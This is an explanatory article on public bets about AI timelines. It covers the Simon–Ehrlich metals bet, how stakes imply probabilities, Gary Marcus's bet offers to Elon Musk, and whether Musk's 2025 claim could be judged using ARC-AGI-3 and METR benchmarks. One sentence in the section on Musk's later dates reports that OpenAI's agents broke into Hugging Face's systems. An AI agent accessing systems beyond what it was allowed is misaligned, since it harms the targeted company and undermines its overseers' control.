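# Public bets on AI timelines, and the 2024 million-dollar offer to Elon Musk

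## What is a public bet on a forecast, and what is it for?

In April 2024 Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, guessed that AI smarter than any one human would exist "probably around the end of next year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Marcus then relayed an investor's proposal to raise the bet to $10 million in his open letter *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not reply.

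An offer of this kind invites a public bet, which is a wager that named people make on a stated outcome and announce so that others can see who was right. Musk's guess was a timeline claim, a statement about when AI will reach a given ability or have a given effect. Many timeline claims concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Wadhwa and Marcus, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, describe it as AI "with the power and flexibility of human intelligence". Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, contrasts it with narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess or folds proteins. Neither description specifies what a system would have to do to qualify, and researchers have no agreed test. This makes AGI hard to bet on, because somebody has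 to decide who pays.

Each person in a bet is the other's counterparty, and each puts up a stake, the amount they pay if they lose. The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide who has won, and they can be surprisingly hard to write. Carden (2013), an economist, wanted to bet his colleagues that public intellectuals would have a "betting norm" within ten years, but noticed that they would first have to agree on what a betting norm was. Where the criteria leave room for interpretation, the two sides can name a judge. The terms that Marcus later agreed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, let the judges consult whomever they wish and take months to decide. They also require that an AI system be able to do a task at modest cost, for which the two men suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.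 Bettors who doubt that the loser will pay can use escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes until the judge has decided.

### How stakes imply a probability

Suppose Ann expects an event and Ben doubts it. Ann will pay Ben $3 if the event does not happen, and Ben will pay Ann $1 if it does. If the probability of the event is p, Ann's average gain is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3, so she makes money on average only if the event is more than 75 percent likely. This threshold is her break-even probability. In general, it equals her own stake divided by the sum of both stakes, which here is 3 / (3 + 1).

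Ben's average gain is the same sum with the sign reversed, 3 − 4p, so he profits on average when the event is less than 75 percent likely. Both of them can therefore think the bet is good if Ann's probability is above 75 percent and Ben's is below it. An onlooker learns these limits but not the exact probabilities, since Ann would accept whether she thought the event 76 percent or 99 percent likely. The rule also counts only money. Someone who enjoys the publicity may take a bet at poor odds, and someone who dislikes having cash tied up for years may turn down a good one.

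A forecaster who publishes a probability has, in effect, named betting odds. Nate Silver's model gave Barack Obama a 75 to 80 percent chance of winning the 2012 American presidential election, or odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, and Silver offered one of his critics a bet. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, noting that Silver ought to be willing to take either side at those odds.

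### Bets and prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who buys such a contract at 30 cents risks 30 cents to win 70, so she breaks even on average if the event has a 30 percent chance of happening. An observer can therefore read the price as the crowd's rough estimate of the event's probability.

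A prediction market uses the same arithmetic as Ann and Ben's bet, but the arrangement is different. It can work much like a futures exchange, which sells contracts on goods such as corn. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics explains that a futures exchange puts a clearinghouse between buyers and sellers. The clearinghouse guarantees both sides of the trade, so neither has to know or trust the other. The price can move many times a day as news arrives, whereas two people who bet with each other fix their odds once, when they agree, and put their names to the bet.

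The Musk episode involved both the offer of a public bet and a prediction market. A reader of Marcus's newsletter set up the market on whether Musk would accept, and Marcus reported in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that 93 percent thought he would not. The market gave useful information about the crowd's view of Musk, but it could not show how confident Musk himself was about AI, as a bet in his name might have.

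### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The best-known public bet on a forecast was about metal prices. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought population growth would end in greater abundance. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* summarises his argument that people respond to a price rise by consuming less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, and that these responses eventually push the price below where it began.

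Ehrlich had also written that he would take even money on England not existing in the year 2000. Even money means equal stakes, so the break-even probability is 50 percent. This was a strong claim, but it would have been very hard to judge because it was unclear what would count as England not existing. Simon said he would take the bet, then proposed a more practical one. Ehrlich could choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that the material's price, corrected for inflation, would fall by that date.

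Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at 1980 prices, for a $1,000 basket. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more in real terms ten years later, and they would pay him if it cost less. Both sides signed a contract in October 1980, which said the bet would be void if the United States was at war on a given day in September 1990.

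The payment in this bet grew with the change in price, unlike Ann's and Ben's fixed stakes, so the break-even rule does not apply directly. Ehrlich's side could lose at most the value of the basket, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. A few very large price rises could have made the bet profitable for Ehrlich on average, even if prices fell more often than they rose.

All five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 from California, with no note, according to WUTC's *A Bet, Five Metals And The Future Of The Planet* (2014). HumanProgress puts the real fall in the basket's price at 36 percent, while Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) puts it at more than 50 percent. The lower figure is probably right. If consumer prices rose by about 60 percent over the decade, $1,000 in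 1980 was equivalent to $1,600 in 1990, and 36 percent of $1,600 is $576. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the cheque by the original $1,000.

Losing did not change Ehrlich's mind. In a newspaper column on bets about the environment, Meadows (1991) quotes him comparing Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far. Meadows also reports that some people thought Simon was lucky in his timing, since the second oil shock had pushed mineral prices to a peak just as the bet began. Others thought Ehrlich had chosen the wrong indicator, because cartels, speculators and governments all move prices. They thought a physical measure, such as the grade of mined ore, would have tracked depletion better.

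The complaint about timing can be checked. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet from every possible starting year, using inflation-adjusted prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year periods. His average return would have been 12.8 percent, or about $128 on a $1,000 basket. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5 percent of the time. The decade the two men actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him in the series.

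But the 99 periods overlap heavily, and 109 years contain only about ten separate decades, so 61.6 percent is much weaker evidence than it would be from 99 independent trials. Kiel and colleagues themselves cite an earlier count, by decades, in which Simon won five out of ten by large margins. The paper *Better lucky than good* (2022) supports their view. It treats the bet as an investment problem, examines what each man could have known in 1980, and concludes that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully built portfolio.

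HumanProgress gets the opposite result by measuring the working time needed to buy the metals, which is their price divided by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers. On this measure, with data up to 2019, Simon wins 54.2 percent of 110 ten-year periods. When HumanProgress also applies the war clause and drops the years in which it considers the United States to have been at war, he wins 69.9 percent of the remaining 73. The contract doesn't use working time, though it is arguably the better measure of abundance. Applying the war clause is also a problem, because the United States last declared war in the 1940s and HumanProgress has to decide that Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror count.

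Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data ran the bet decade by decade for each metal separately and found wins for both men. According to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, she also found that prices in 2022 were not much different from those in 1900, although the world was producing 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This brought her closer to Simon's view. The long run mattered to both men, especially Simon, but as Econlib notes, a long-run bet is hard to make because one of the bettors may not live to pay or collect.

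The bet settled what five metals cost after ten years, but it did little to resolve the argument about scarcity. When the outcome depends heavily on the starting year, a single result should change an onlooker's view only slightly.

### Four meanings of "accountability"

People who want forecasters to bet often say that betting would hold them accountable. This can mean at least four things, and a bet may achieve one but not the others.

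A public bet can make a claim precise. Simon and Ehrlich started with whether England would survive and ended up betting on the prices of metals such as tin, which anyone could look up. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* that a bet has force because both sides agree beforehand on what counts, so a loser who later claims to have really won looks ridiculous. This seems right, but the precise claim can differ from the one people were arguing about, and they can agree to a measure they don't think is very important. Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues had agreed to bet on metals even though they considered renewable resources a better indicator. When he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet, on 15 trends such as temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person, Simon refused. He compared it to betting on the condition of a running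 track when the dispute was about how fast the athletes would run.

Another meaning is that a bet gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate. Tabarrok proposed that *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, put part of his salary into a bet at the odds his model implied, choose his side at random, and tell him which side he had only after the election. Silver would then have no reason to favour either candidate, and Tabarrok thought he would care a great deal about getting the forecast right. But the scheme would give him no financial reason to be accurate. Suppose the model gives Obama 75 percent and the true figure is 60. At 3 to 1, a bet on Obama loses 60 cents on average for each dollar the other side puts up, and a bet against him gains 60 cents. If Silver's side is chosen at random, his average result is zero, however bad his model is. He has something to lose from a bad model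 only when an informed opponent can choose the side, as happens when a forecaster offers a bet in public and a critic accepts. The stake also has to be large enough to influence the forecaster. Simon first proposed $10,000 but cut it to $1,000 because he said the principle was the point, and a third share of a $576 loss, ten years off, can't have given Ehrlich much reason to revise his forecasts.

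A bet may also show whether someone believes their own claim, since they lose their stake if they are wrong, but a sincere claim can still be inaccurate. Ehrlich's willingness to sign suggests that he did expect the metals to become scarcer, and over that decade he was wrong.

Finally, a bet can leave a record of a forecast and penalize the forecaster for being wrong. This one was still being retold when Ehrlich died in 2026, at 93, and Reason's obituary described it down to the seven cents. The penalty is harder to measure. The money was trivial, and Meadows, writing a few months after the cheque arrived, thought the bet had not changed any minds. Paul Sabin, a Yale historian who wrote a book about the bet, wonders whether it did some harm by helping to frame environmental debate as a contest between certain catastrophe and no problem at all. A forecaster can also leave a record by publishing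 a dated prediction, but a bet adds an opponent who has a reason to remember it.

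## What was offered to Elon Musk in 2024, and what came of it?

Marcus had tried to bet with Musk two years earlier. At the end of May 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 felt like "a pivotal year". According to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022), he added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Marcus answered the next day with an open letter and an offer to bet $100,000.

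### The 2022 offer

In the letter Marcus told Musk that "AGI" was too vague a term to bet on, which was bad for both of them. He defined it as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with coining the term in its current usage, said he was happy with that. Marcus then proposed five tasks, adapted from a list he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to:

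- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and what their conflicts are
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing together existing libraries
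- translate any published mathematical proof from ordinary language into symbols that can be formally checked

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks. If it managed only one or two, Marcus would win, because he thought that would not show general ability. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. Under the original terms, three specialised programs, each good at one task, could arguably have won the bet for Musk. Musk hadn't accepted the offer, so Marcus was free to tighten the terms.

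Marcus named one sum for the bet, which suggests equal stakes and a break-even probability of 50 percent. Someone who would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029 presumably puts its probability well above that. Forecasters also came to favour Musk's side. According to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, which pools its users' probabilities, forecasters in January 2025 gave a 96 percent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. They gave 99 percent for the novel and 90 percent for the proofs. These forecasts may not apply to Marcus's tightened version of the bet, because they could come true with separate systems each achieving a different task.

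The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's $100,000, and within days other backers had brought the total to $500,000. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested placing the bet on Long Bets, a site for public predictions where, according to VentureBeat (2022), people stake money for philanthropy. Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the site, offered to host the bet, and Wadhwa and Marcus reported that he would put it alongside an older one between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The organisers of the World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate, and Marcus told VentureBeat that he would welcome one "with or without cash on the line".

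Musk accepted neither the bet nor the debate. Marcus wrote in an update on 7 June 2022, a week after his letter, that he still hadn't heard from Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for Musk but real money to them. They argued that he should either take the bet or admit that his pronouncements were hunches. The Next Web called him the "PT Barnum of tech".

### What Musk said in April 2024

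By the spring of 2024 Musk had brought his date forward. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of AI predictions, he posted on X on 13 March that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He thought it would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029.

He repeated the claim on 8 April in a live interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager, Norges Bank Investment Management. In support, he said that the amount of computing equipment dedicated to AI seemed to be growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months, and that there were also "many, many software breakthroughs". He called the resulting curve "insane". "My guess is that we'll have AI that is smarter than any one human", he said, "probably around the end of next year".

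If hardware grew tenfold every nine months, there would have been about 200 times as much of it by the end of 2025. But Musk didn't explain why that much hardware should produce that level of intelligence rather than a lower or higher one. In an essay for Fortune (2025), Marcus later connected the projection to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that adding computing power will eventually produce superhuman machines by itself. His own doubts rested on his argument in the 2022 letter that AI systems trained on huge amounts of data handle common situations well and unusual ones badly, and that driverless cars had been stuck on this problem for years. More hardware helps Musk's case only if it also solves this problem, which is roughly where the two men disagree.

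Musk hedged his prediction with "my guess", "probably" and "around". He also made it conditional on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand, according to the press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year*. Headlines mostly left out these qualifications. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the hedged sentence in full, but its title omits "my guess" and "probably".

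In the same interview, Musk also predicted that within five years the "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans. Gizmodo quoted a fuller version, in which he compared AI with all humans working together with the help of computers. Morris reported it as AI being smarter than "every human on earth", which is hard to distinguish from the claim about the end of 2025. Marcus said he didn't really understand the five-year prediction and asked what sentient compute was. He offered to bet only on the claim about the end of 2025.

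Morris also gave readers reasons for caution. Musk had previously expected full AGI in 2029, about four years later than his new date. He had been trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI, aiming to raise its valuation to $18 billion. He also had a record of missed dates. He had said for years that self-driving Teslas were imminent, and Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late.

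### The million-dollar offer and its missing terms

Marcus made his $1 million offer in a post on X. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor and the chief executive of ingk.com, offered to raise it to $10 million. On 9 April, the day after the interview, Marcus included both offers in his open letter and asked Musk, "Are you in?" A reader commented on the letter that he would put in $50 million of venture capitalists' money.

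The letter contains a claim, a deadline and a sum of money, but Marcus named no odds, judge, escrow or resolution criteria. When he summarised his post on X a few days later, he described the bet a little more fully, as a bet that 2025 would end without AGI "superior to the smartest individual humans", but he still supplied none of the missing terms. He also did not explain how he and Hankejh would divide the $10 million if they lost.

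The stake was 20 times as large as in 2022, but the terms were much less detailed. The offer was an invitation to negotiate a bet, since Musk could have said yes without knowing what would count as winning. One reader of Marcus's newsletter thought Marcus would recognise real AGI, but asked how he would get Musk to admit that a system wasn't real AGI.

Musk had still not replied when Marcus wrote his follow-up. In it, Marcus took Musk's claim to mean that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. On this reading, he and Hankejh would win by finding a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Marcus guessed that there were hundreds of these at the time, and perhaps millions.

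This test was far harder for Musk to win than the 2022 one, which required only three tasks out of five. Marcus listed 14 things he thought AI could not do soon. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as learning a new video game within hours, writing an obituary without made-up facts, or making breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other three were Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. He allowed that AI might manage some of the 14 by the deadline, but doubted it would manage them all.

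The list doesn't fit his own reading very well. Seven of the 14 tasks need a body or a vehicle, including cleaning a house and riding a mountain bike along forest trails, and most people wouldn't call those intellectual work. Musk could reasonably have objected to those seven, but he would still have had to address the other seven.

Marcus didn't expect Musk to accept, and counted himself among the 93 percent in his reader's prediction market who thought the same. "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either", he wrote, because he considered Musk's claim almost certainly untrue. *The Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's representatives about the bet and got no reply.

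The offer did get press coverage, some of it confused. Gizmodo mentioned Marcus's $1 million in a sceptical article, and noted with amusement that technical problems on X had cut short an interview about superhuman AI. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista wrongly reported that Marcus had offered a million dollars to any scientist who could refute his own predictions about AI. It presented the story as a secret plan to destroy Musk, and its headline changed Hankejh's $10 million to $10 billion.

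### Musk's later dates

There was no bet to settle when 2025 ended, and whether Musk's guess had failed depends on what "smarter" meant. In March 2025, Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, had also listed him among the chief executives who expected AI to do most laptop work at least as well as people within four years. This is a weaker claim with a later deadline, although it is Pillay's summary of several executives' views and not a quotation from Musk.

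In August 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence "in around five years", according to Bersin's *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*. He had also said five years in April 2024, so the implied date had moved from 2029 to 2031.

Musk made a more specific prediction on 31 August, in a reply on X to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel. Rauch was discussing how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and remarked that people were running out of things to say AI couldn't do. Musk replied that by the end of 2027 AI would have a superhuman ability to do "anything digital (that doesn’t require shaping atoms)", as reported by Raj (2026) in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*.

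Two days later, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) presented the 2024 quotation as new, then admitted that it was not. "Essentially, all he did was quietly push back the date", Marcus wrote of Musk. Marcus had offered Musk another million dollars, and wrote of the two offers that "neither time did he respond". The article gives no terms for the new bet.

Marcus is right that the date moved, but Musk also changed the claim itself. The 2026 claim leaves out physical work, which removes half of Marcus's 2024 list and the cooking task from 2022. In other ways the new claim is bolder. Musk dropped "my guess" and "probably". He also wrote "anything", so the strict reading that Marcus had to infer in 2024 is now close to what Musk said, at least for digital work. The claim would be false if the best AI were not superhuman at even one digital task at the end of 2027. This makes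 it a somewhat better subject for a bet, although the two sides would still have to agree on what "superhuman" means for something like a novel.

News reports were again imprecise about the wording. Raj put "anything digital that humans can" in quotation marks, though the last three words aren't in the post. The Free Press Journal repeated a summary from X, according to which Musk had named coding, legal work, accounting and several other fields, but his post mentions none of them. On 23 September, Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, gave the prediction in Russian as AI surpassing people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. That may only be a loose headline, but if it is accurate, Musk had dropped the restriction to digital work within a month and given himself an extra year.

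In September, Marcus also argued more broadly that journalists repeat executives' predictions without checking their records or asking who gains. He believes that Musk's forecasts serve to drive up his companies' share prices. He made an exception for Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who had challenged Musk in an interview. The complaint seems too broad for 2022 and 2024, when The Next Web, Gizmodo and Morris were all openly sceptical. It fits the coverage of the August 2026 post better, though even then the Free Press Journal warned readers that Musk had made aggressive AI predictions before.

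In November Musk said that superintelligence had already arrived. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had said that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes Musk's response on 22 November as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He didn't name the system he meant. Nobody had yet verified the proof, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun objected that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions and that robots couldn't match an untrained eight-year-old. LeCun's examples are physical, so they count against a general claim of superintelligence but not against Musk's narrower claim from August.

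Even by Musk's own account, the announcement came almost 11 months after the date he had guessed in 2024. A week later, according to sia.ru's *Маск*, a Russian news report, he agreed with a forecast that AI and robots would far surpass every kind of human activity, but added that exact timing matters enormously for investment decisions. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have answered Marcus.

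### Musk and other people's bets

Musk has made at least one large bet on a forecast, if the podcaster and neuroscientist Sam Harris is right. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports Harris's account, which he published in a Substack essay in January 2025. Harris says that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Musk bet him $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would have fewer than 35,000 cases. When Harris tried to raise the threshold to 3.5 million, he says, Musk told him he had lost his mind and insisted on 35,000.

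Musk was risking $1 million to win $1,000, so he needed a 1,000,000 / 1,001,000 chance of winning, or about 99.9 percent, to break even. If he meant the bet seriously, he had to be almost certain that cases would stay below 35,000. A few weeks later, the official count of deaths alone reached that number. Harris says he then texted Musk to ask whether 35,000 deaths plus 600,000 cases was more than 35,000 cases, got no answer, and never recovered the friendship.

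This is Harris's account of a private bet, and he and Musk have since fallen out badly. Musk has called Harris "mentally ill" and "an utter idiot", and Harris has called Musk a bully. Harris did publish text messages that he says they exchanged at the time. Musk's representatives did not immediately respond when Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, asked for comment, so his side is missing. He may also have offered those odds as a figure of speech between friends and never thought of the million dollars as a debt.

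Musk does sometimes comment on public bets about his forecasts. Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer, had promised to shave his head on camera if Tesla delivered its driverless Cybercab for under $30,000 by the end of 2026. In November Tesla opened pre-orders to selected customers at $29,990, with deliveries expected in December, and a Tesla supporter complained that Brownlee hadn't conceded. "He’s a chicken", Musk wrote, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Elon Musk call MKBHD a chicken?* (2026). The Next Web had called Musk the same thing over Marcus's offer in 2022. Brownlee showed that he had ordered one of the cars but didn't concede. He said the bet was about a "publicly available" car, and that Tesla had so far delivered none and was taking orders by invitation only.

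## Could the claim about 2025 have been judged true or false?

If Musk had replied "yes" to Marcus's open letter and the two had not agreed on written rules, a judge would have had to decide on 31 December 2025 whether AI was "smarter than any one human", with $10 million at stake. Several readers of Marcus's newsletter saw this problem in April 2024. One wrote that without an objective test the bet was "effectively meaningless". Another compared the claim to saying that a tractor is stronger than a person, which is true for pulling hay wagons but not for cutting diamonds. The reader who wondered how Marcus would get Musk to admit defeat also expected that, by the end of 2025, halfway reasonable people would be arguing that AGI had arrived. About a month after the deadline, four researchers argued in *Nature* that it had.

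The word "any" is ambiguous too. One reader noted that some people have severe intellectual disabilities, so being smarter than some individual human is a very low bar. Marcus answered that a bet on that version would be pointless, and that he didn't think Musk meant it. This still leaves at least three readings that someone could seriously defend:

- AI can do every intellectual task that any human can do.
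- AI can replace a top professional in most desk work.
- AI beats the best humans on a broad set of tests.

A judge could fairly consider only systems that existed by the deadline. But testing takes time, so some of the best evidence about what AI could do at the end of 2025 appeared over the following months.

### Every intellectual task

Marcus understood Musk this way, partly because of remarks Musk made on Joe Rogan's podcast in March 2024, which Marcus described as slightly clearer. Musk's later statements fit this reading. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him defining digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He said it might arrive in 2025 and, if not, "next year for sure". While xAI was building its Grok 3 model, he said AI would do "any cognitive task" within the next few years, which Marcus called "an unacknowledged retrenchment".

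On this reading, Marcus needed to find only one failure, and he very probably would have. Suppose AI had a 99 percent chance of managing each task on a list, and the chances were independent. Its chance of managing every task would be about 93 percent for a list of seven (0.99⁷) and about 5 percent for a list of 300. Real tasks aren't independent, since a model that can write one kind of document can usually write another, so the true figure would fall more slowly. But Marcus could choose his counterexample from everything people do with their minds.

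The physical tasks on Marcus's April 2024 list, such as looking after children in a strange house, wouldn't have helped him much, because a judge might well have excluded them, as he and Brundage excluded robotics from their later bet. The remaining tasks included following a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solving original puzzles in it.

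The video game task is the easiest of these to check, because the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, designed a benchmark very much like it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of new games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so the player has to work out how each game works by trying things.

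The foundation asked ten members of the public to try each game, and kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. This is what it means when it says humans can solve 100 percent of the games. No single person had to solve them all, and many attempts failed, but two successful players per game are enough for a claim about what any human can do.

If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI's score for that level is (h/a)². An AI that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last level is worth a third.

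When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent and Grok-4.20, from Musk's company, scored 0.10 percent. All four were newer than the models a judge could have considered at the deadline, so those earlier models would probably not have done better.

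Squaring makes these scores lower than a plain success rate would be, but it doesn't fully explain why they are so low. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves on a level as the typical person. A model that finished every level just within that limit would have scored about 4 percent. The launch scores are far below this, so the models mostly failed to finish levels. A model could have earned 0.5 percent by completing only the first level of each game, in three to four times as many moves as a person.

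Musk could have objected that the models were tested without help. A team at Duke University built a harness, which is software around a model that manages its memory and lets it use tools. With this harness, Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0 with or without the harness. Specialised programs had also done better than the unaided models. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winning program, which mainly searched for moves that changed the image, scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games, still far below what people scored.

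On 31 December 2025, then, people could almost certainly learn new games of this kind and AI mostly could not. On this reading, Musk would have lost without the judge having to consider physical tasks, such as those involving kitchens or mountain bikes. Marcus reached the same verdict in his review of the year, where he counted at most four of the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage as solved, and possibly none. He is not neutral, but the benchmark supports his verdict.

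### Most desk work

Replacing a top professional in most desk work is a weaker requirement, since AI could fail at many things and still meet it. The most useful measurements come from METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI systems work on their own. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the form

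p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Before the deadline, METR had published one estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) made a new estimate using more tasks and got 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. These intervals are very wide, partly because there were few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that METR thought would take a person at least eight hours, it had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

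In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256. The correction doesn't change the verdict on Musk's claim, because even the top of the January interval is about 12 hours of work with a 50 percent failure rate.

A professional has to be more reliable than that. In December, METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. A curve fitted to both December figures gives the model a 43 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. Few employers would keep a senior professional who failed one in five half-hour assignments and more than half of the day-long ones. The gap is large, even though the comparison is a little harsh because METR's human times come only from people who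 finished the task.

The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where AI was strong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR also compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than with an experienced employee who knows the background.

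Results outside software could be much worse. In January 2026, one of the original time-horizon study's main authors wrote for METR that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon on such tasks would be between three and eight minutes. The same author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, one of Marcus's physical tasks.

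An example from everyday use matches the poor results on computer tasks. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. One failure is little evidence of how often the product worked. But Newport's broader point is that programmers had tools such as Claude Code and Codex by then, while people in other desk jobs had nothing comparable.

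Programming would have been Musk's best argument. He could also have quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2026 that new models had gone from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. But this was a loose estimate from someone selling the models. In the same interview, Brockman said he was only "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and, according to R&D World, expected AI to handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer within the next couple of years. Musk would have struggled to convince a judge that this had happened in 2025 when OpenAI's president was still predicting it in 2026.

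### A broad set of tests

Musk would have had a better case if the judge had looked at exam results. By the end of 2025, leading models could win gold medals in academic olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, according to Johnson, who summarised the *Nature* essay for the University of California. In a March 2025 study, people who chatted with both OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a human judged the model to be the human 73 percent of the time.

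These results are expert-level, but they don't quite show that AI beat the best humans. Dozens of teenagers win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad every year, so a model can win gold and still score well below the top contestant. Passing for human in conversation shows that a model can imitate people, which is a different skill from outperforming them.

Other tests gave the opposite result. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, asks the player to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports that panels of people solved every task and that the average person scored 60 percent. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent, but the competition limited how much computing an entry could use, so the score understates what the largest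 models could do. A judge would therefore have needed to specify which systems counted and how much computing they could use.

The judge would also have had to decide how much weight to give each test, because the word "smarter" doesn't specify this. Suppose AI scores 95 on exams where the best person scores 85, and 25 on puzzles where the best person scores 60. If exams make up a share w of the total, AI comes out ahead when 10w is greater than 35(1 − w), or when w is above about 78 percent. Musk could win by arguing that exams matter most, and Marcus could win by asking for equal weights.

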